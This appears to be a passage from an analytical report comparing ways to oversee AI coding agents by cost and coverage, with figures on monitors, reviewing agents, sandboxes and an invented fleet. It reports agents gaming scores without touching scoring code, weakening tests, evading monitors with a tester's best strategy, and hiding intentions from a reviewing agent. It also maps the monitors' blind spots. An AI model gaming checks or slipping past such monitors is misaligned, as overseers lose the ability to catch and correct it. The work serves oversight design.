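The most common recommendation is to put monitors, logs and tests where the agent can't write to them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends read-only storage outside the agent's workspace, and logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones. It also says a modified agent should never be able to give itself wider access than its parent had. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system built this way, in which a fixed check accepts only edits to the agent's own tooling. The paper still advises people to review the resulting code before using it.

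The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show that the protection also has to cover whatever the check reads. If the software that runs a command also records it, an agent can't remove the record by editing its own program.

Barring agents from editing tests can slow their work, because they often have good reasons to make changes. A new feature can make an old test wrong, and if only people may change tests, the agent has to wait for someone to do it. In the invented fleet, 4 edits a day at ten minutes each would take only 40 minutes of staff time, but the agents could lose hours waiting. A sensible compromise is to let agents edit ordinary tests and protect a smaller set of essential ones, which someone then has to choose and maintain.

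A fixed baseline costs less to run but goes out of date. If the fleet doubles in size, edits to tests will probably double too, which could set off the alarm even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed. Counting edits per hundred merged changes removes much of this problem, although merging many trivial changes would lower the rate. A company can also keep two baselines, a recent one to detect sudden changes and an old one to detect drift, and have a person approve any reset of the old one.

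### Testing again, on something new

Hidden tests make gaming harder, but they lose value each time someone uses them to choose between versions. Suppose 80 versions of an agent can all solve half of the tasks, and each attempts 100 with independent results. The standard error is 5 percentage points. The highest of the 80 scores will on average be about 62%, or 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, although no version is better than any other. A company that picks the top scorer should therefore test it again on tasks it didn't use to choose. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise proposes adopting a change only when validation gives enough evidence that it helps on users' tasks, and keeping the old version otherwise. This requires a steady supply of new tasks, which people have to write or check.

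A company can also re-test after every change of tooling. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a program outside the agent that controls which of the agent's updates are kept. An update has to improve the targeted behaviour without making protected cases worse, and the program later re-tests all the accepted updates together. Testing them together matters because the harm in the HarnessX case came from the combination of edits.

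Such testing can be expensive. The Decoder reported that one two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, or $275 for each of 80 versions, including writing and testing the changes. If 15 of the invented fleet's 300 daily changes altered its tooling, they would cost about $4,100 a day at that rate. The $275 already reflects testing in stages, in which a version that fails the first ten tasks gets no further tests.

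*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating these changes like those to safety-critical software, by trying them on a small share of the work and keeping a way to restore the old version. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that restoring a version undoes only the effects that the system has a way to reverse. For consequential actions, it also recommends authorisation and spending limits.

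### Comparing versions, with a different kind of monitor

Comparing versions is much cheaper than re-testing them, which costs $275 per version. In Wang and colleagues' test of 1,801 samples, Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and cost $7.90, less than half a cent per sample. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, found 86.7% but flagged 9.3% of the harmless lookalikes and cost $244, about 14 cents per sample. The company also has to keep every old version where the agent can't alter it, and people have to check what the model flags.

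A monitor that resembles the agent may overlook the same things. In *You've got it*, henryaj contrasts a fighter jet system that takes over when a crash is imminent with one Claude model checking another. Unlike a second pilot, the jet system watches for one specific danger and does so in a different way from the pilot.

This is an argument from analogy, and Wang and colleagues' results give it little support. Sol wrote the planted edits, yet it found slightly more of them than Claude Opus 5, which found 84.2%. However, Sol had been instructed to break a particular rule when it wrote them. A shared blind spot is more likely when a model does harm without recognising it, which the test didn't cover.

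A simple program is certainly unlike the agent it checks. For example, it can calculate a fingerprint of each protected file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and compare it with one stored earlier. This takes almost no computing power, and an agent's explanation can't influence the result. But the program can't tell whether a change was harmful, so a person or another model still has to judge each one. It would also have missed the problem in Anthropic's experiment, where the agents gamed the score without altering the scoring code.

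## How do the methods compare in coverage and cost?

The table compares the methods, with separate columns for approval by people and approval by models. Hours and computing costs cover one day of the invented fleet's work, with 200,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and 300 merged changes. "No known measurement" means that nobody appears to have published the figure.

| | Human approval | Model approval | Code review | Sampling | Pattern monitoring |
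|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | One proposed action | One proposed action and its context | The lines of a proposed change | A chosen share of actions or sessions | Sequences, clusters and counts across many actions |
| Coverage | Every action that triggers a prompt | Every action on Anthropic's main internal platform | 68% of pull requests at one company | 1% of actions in this example | 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic |
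| Best available detection rate | 13.6% of dangerous commands | 83% of real overreaching actions | People: no known measurement for harmful changes. Models: 86.7% of planted edits | No known measurement | 5 of 7 real reckless or insecure sessions; about 0% against a tester's best strategy |
| Latency | None, but the agent waits; no known measurement of the wait | None, but the agent waits a few seconds | Before the merge, but after the agent has run the code | Often days; no known measurement | 30 minutes for serious cases at OpenAI |
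| Human cost | 556 hours | About 2 hours | 150 hours | 67 hours | 68 hours |
| Computing cost | None | $7 to $96 | None for people, up to $41 for models | None | About 176 processor-hours |
| Main blind spot | Harm that depends on the order of events | Actions that skip the check | Anything that leaves no trace in merged code | Rare, isolated harm | Harm that looks normal or unfamiliar to the monitor |

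The detection rates come from very different tests, so they can't rank the methods by themselves. The hours are easier to compare.

### Hours for each harmful action found

| Method | Work in one day | Hours | Harmful actions found | Hours per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 200,000 actions at 10 seconds | 556 | 2.72 | 204 |
| Sampling | 2,000 actions at 2 minutes | 67 | 0.2 | 333 |
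| Pattern monitoring | 817 alerts at 5 minutes | 68 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| Code review | 45,000 lines at 300 an hour | 150 | Unknown | At least 7.5 |

The approval row uses the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, and the monitoring row uses the error rates of auto mode's classifier. Monitoring takes little review effort per harmful action found because such actions are far more common among its alerts than in a random sample.

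The comparison is a little unfair to human approval, because the sampling and monitoring rows assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If people answering prompts also recognised every one, they would find all 20 at 28 hours each, still almost seven times as long as monitoring takes. If the people reading alerts recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions in them, monitoring would take 30 hours for each one found.

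Code review finds only harm that leaves a trace in code. If all 20 harmful actions left a trace and reviewers recognised every one, 150 hours of review would average 7.5 hours per harmful action found. If only 5 left a trace and reviewers caught 60% of those, the average would be 50 hours. But the 150 hours should not all be counted as oversight, because reviewers also find ordinary bugs in that time.

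Having a model approve actions takes few human hours. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent at OpenAI reviews requests from Codex to act outside its sandbox, the area where it may work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

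At those rates, the invented fleet would send 14,400 requests to the reviewing agent and 60 questions to people, who would need 2 hours to answer them at two minutes each. If people answered all 14,400 requests themselves, at ten seconds each, they would need 40 hours. The sandbox therefore provides most of the saving, cutting people's time from 556 hours to 40, and the reviewing agent cuts it from 40 to 2. But the sandbox also lets 93% of the actions run without anyone checking them first, and these may include edits to tests and notes in the project folder.

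OpenAI, the vendor, reports that the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing agent doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions.

### When the behaviour is unfamiliar

The monitor requires little review time per problem found only if it can detect the behaviour. False alarms take up nearly all of the reviewers' time, so checking a day's alarms still takes about 67 hours when the monitor catches almost nothing.

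| Detection rate for this behaviour | Harmful actions found | Hours per find |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| 32% | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 33 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 333 |
| 0% | 0 | No finds |

Anthropic's monitor detected 32% of hard cases, in which long stretches of harmless work came before and after the harm. If the monitor's detection rate fell below 13.6%, human approval would find more harm than the monitor, provided that people do no worse on the unfamiliar behaviour. Human approval would cost less per find only if the monitor's rate fell below about 1.6%. A 1% random sample with perfect reviewers finds 1% of the harm, so it would match the monitor if the monitor's rate fell to 1%.

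So the ranking by cost holds unless the monitor misses almost all harmful actions, as Anthropic's did when METR's tester used their best strategy. Against an agent using such a strategy, a random sample finds one harmful action every five days on average, while the monitor finds none.

### Computing cost and delay

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) provides independent figures for model approval. The software intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. A model judges whether each call is safe and necessary for the task, then allows or denies it.

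An average coding task produced 28,167 of these decisions. Fixed rules and stored decisions settled all but 7.8 of them. Each remaining decision took the model 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048. Supervision raised the cost of a task by 38% and its duration from 60 to 108 seconds, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. Without the rules and stored decisions, supervising a task with the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13.

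At that price, having a model judge every action the invented fleet takes in a day would cost $96. Judging only the 14,400 requests to leave the sandbox would cost about $7. The true figures could be several times higher, because real sessions are longer than these test tasks and a model costs more to run when it reads more context. They would still be much lower than the wages for 556 hours.

Monitors that reason at length need much more computation. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), one such monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's turn, and 41 to 64 times as much when the agent was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word. Each call took 33 seconds, longer than the agent's turn, which took 6 to 30 seconds depending on the model. Handling 24 calls together reduced the processor time to 3.2 seconds per call. At that rate, checking all 200,000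 actions would keep seven or eight high-end processors busy all day. Reading only the 817 alerts, one at a time, would take one processor less than eight hours.

Reading the agent's internal states takes almost no time. The readout in *The Agent Knew* took under 0.02 milliseconds, after an extra pass through the model that took less than 100 milliseconds. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that the scoring step of a similar method takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, not counting the time to move the data. But only someone who runs the model can read its internal states, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use this method.

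A monitor that costs little to run can still warn too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a warning as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to a harmful action and before it carries out the harmful goal. The median length of this window was 10 messages when an attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and 2 when a planted instruction had hijacked the agent. If the agent acts every twenty seconds, these windows last roughly two minutes at most, so a person who takes 30 minutes to read the alert is too late in both cases. The paper's monitors were good at separating harmful sessions from harmless ones but poor at flagging the split requests within the window.

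Joos and Pradel measured the damage this delay allows in a rival system, which stops a program after a suspicious event. Of 340 attacks, 24 did their full damage before the system reacted, and another 37 did part of it.

### Effects on output

Most productivity figures come from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewing agent.

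None of these figures measures useful output. Customers who adopt auto mode early may already be the most productive, and a higher number of pull requests can mean that each one is smaller. An agent that runs for longer without interruption may also spend longer on the wrong approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a possible "small impact" on computing cost but gives no number. Anthropic has since stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier and now covers that cost itself.

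A strict monitor can also stop an agent from doing most of its work. Joos and Pradel tested one that let only 11.5% of attacks succeed, about as few as their own system. But it blocked 72% of harmless actions, and the agent solved 1% of its tasks instead of 71%.

### Why two methods can miss the same harm

If two methods each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same actions, together they still miss 20%. For two methods with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

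m² + r × m × (1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses. With r at 0.5, the two methods together miss 12%.

The correlation between the monitors' misses also determines whether a second monitor is worth the extra reading time. Suppose both monitors raise false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions, mostly different ones. The second then adds about 67 hours of reading a day. If the misses are independent, it finds 3.2 more harmful actions, or one for every 21 hours of reading. With r at 0.5, it finds 1.6 more, or one for every 42 hours. If the misses are identical, it finds no more.

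In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, human testers missed 910 of the 1,053 commands and the classifier missed 116. Both missed 110, more than the roughly 100 expected if their misses were independent. The difference is modest, but bigger than chance would normally produce. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, which made them less useful as a backup to the classifier.

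Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) likewise found that combining monitors helps less as the monitors get better.

Using another developer's model is therefore sensible but may help less than expected. In a pilot with 20 pairs of coding turns, *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) showed that a reviewer from another provider can find significant problems. The pilot is too small to show how much better such a reviewer is than one from the same provider. A separate synthetic test found that the software could count a cancelled review as completed, which would overstate coverage.

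Methods that use different evidence are more likely to miss different things. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated code review as a complement to monitoring an agent's actions and reasoning. Knowing why the first method failed helps in choosing a second. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) sorts the failures of code-review agents by whether the agent opened the faulty file, discussed it and diagnosed the fault correctly. A wider search might help if the agent never opened the file, but if it read the file and misdiagnosed the fault, a similar model would probably make the same mistake.

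### Measuring what the monitor misses

Reading a monitor's alerts shows how many are false but not how much harm the monitor missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people also review a sample of the cases the monitor didn't flag.

In the invented day, the monitor leaves about 199,200 actions unflagged, 3.4 of them harmful. If reviewers check 2,000 of these at random and find nothing, the result would still be consistent with up to about 300 missed harmful actions. After 30 such days, they would have checked 60,000 actions and would expect to find one that was harmful. If they found none, the upper limit would fall to about 10 missed harmful actions a day. Since the monitor finds 16.6 a day, the company could conclude that the monitor catches at least 62% of harmful actions, again assuming perfect reviewers.

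Reaching that conclusion takes 2,000 hours of work. Testing the monitor on 100 planted actions that are known to be harmful is much faster, because a person can judge the results in about eight hours. If the monitor flags 83 of them, its detection rate for such actions is probably between 75% and 90%. However, this test covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. A company still needs the slower random sample for the rest.

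### Dividing the work by risk

Given these costs, people could choose a method based on whether an action is reversible and how much later work depends on it. They would approve irreversible actions in advance and fully review changes to tests and monitors, which are reversible but affect a lot of later work. Pattern monitoring and sampling would cover the rest.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the main reason for this order, which is that a check after an irreversible step can only document the result. Companies already divide some work this way. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected internet addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing such limits into an application's specification, including where a person must approve a step and how far the system may change its own structure.

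Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the hypothetical fleet would take 1,600 irreversible actions a day. Claude labeled the actions, and the data cover many kinds of work, so the share for coding agents could be quite different.

| Part of the work | Check | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 irreversible actions | A person approves each, at 2 minutes | 53 |
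| 2,250 lines that change tests, monitors, permissions or shared instructions | Two people read each line | 15 |
| All actions | People judge the monitor's 817 alerts | 68 |
| 500 random unflagged actions | A person checks each, at 2 minutes | 17 |

The total is 153 hours, about the same as reading all the merged code. To test whether this is worthwhile, suppose that 2 of the 20 harmful actions are irreversible, 10 weaken tests or other safeguards in the protected files, and 8 are of other kinds. Each code reviewer catches 60%, approvers catch 13.6%, and misses are independent.

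| Monitor's detection rate | Found by monitoring alone, 68 hours | Found by the divided system, 153 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 83%, familiar harm | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| 10%, unfamiliar harm | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The extra 85 hours add little when the monitor works, but when it doesn't, reviewers use them to find almost eight more harmful actions. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 15 hours spent reading changes to safeguards. The 60% catch rate is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If each reviewer caught only 13.6%, they would still find one harmful action per 6.6 hours of this reading when the harm is unfamiliar.

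Human approval of irreversible actions does badly in this test, taking 53 hours and stopping 0.27 of the 2 harmful actions on average. It would stop 1.2 if reviewers caught 59.6% of harmful actions, as Yan's participants did. A model with auto mode's detection rate would stop about 1.7, for about a dollar of computing at Joos and Pradel's price. So it makes more sense for a model to check every irreversible action first, and for people to approve only those where a mistake would be very serious. If one in ten needed human approval, approvals would take 5 hours and the whole system would take 105 hours.

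The division also needs a boundary that the agent can't change. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to its reviewing agent, explains that routine actions inside the sandbox get no review. A company that wants people to review changes to tests would therefore have to put those tests outside the area where the agent may write.

### Oversight that adjusts to the user

A fixed division will be too strict for some work and too loose for other work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, May 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to ask. The researchers had surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at important milestones.

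Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to production settings. A small statistical model then scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer refused similar ones. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary, and those below 0.20 were held for the developer to decide. Each decision by the developer adjusts the model.

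The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 write operations. For an invented cautious developer, a judging model decided that 4 operations needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all 4 of these and 2 others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only 2 of the 4. For a permissive developer, no check-ins were necessary. Hedwig still asked 4 times, while Claude Code never asked.

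This shows that the mechanism works, but it is little evidence that it improves oversight. The developers' decisions were synthetic, each condition ran once, and Hedwig started with 60 training decisions while Claude Code had none. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible.

A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that people may approve actions out of habit. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins if they approve at least 90% of actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many probably do so by habit. A system that treats habitual approval as trust would ask these users less often, so their inattention would gradually become the rule. Fixed rules limit the damage, and a company could also let the system learn only from decisions that people took time over.

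### Why keep more human review than these costs suggest?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that agents now catch so much that human review is no longer worth the time. It cites research that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. The paper is right that the benefit of human review depends on what people would catch that agents miss. But nobody has measured this for harmful changes, so its conclusion is premature.

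Comparing methods by hours per find also assumes that every find is equally valuable. If a missed change to a monitor leads to 500 hours of repairs, even random sampling is worthwhile at 333 hours per find. If the repairs take 20 hours, only monitoring and reviewing protected files are worthwhile.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that less review may also erode the skills overseers need. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of the 21 engineers were worried about understanding their own codebase less well, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. The survey did not measure whether either had happened. A company also uses reviewers' judgements to calibrate its monitor, so cutting review makes it harder to notice that the monitor is getting worse.

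Selective review would take far fewer developers than reading everything. Developers usually spend 10–15% of their time on review, which is four to six hours in a 40-hour week and enough to read 1,200 to 1,800 lines. At that rate, it would take 125 to 188 developers to read everything the invented fleet merges in five days, but only 13 to 19 to have two people read every change to its safeguards.
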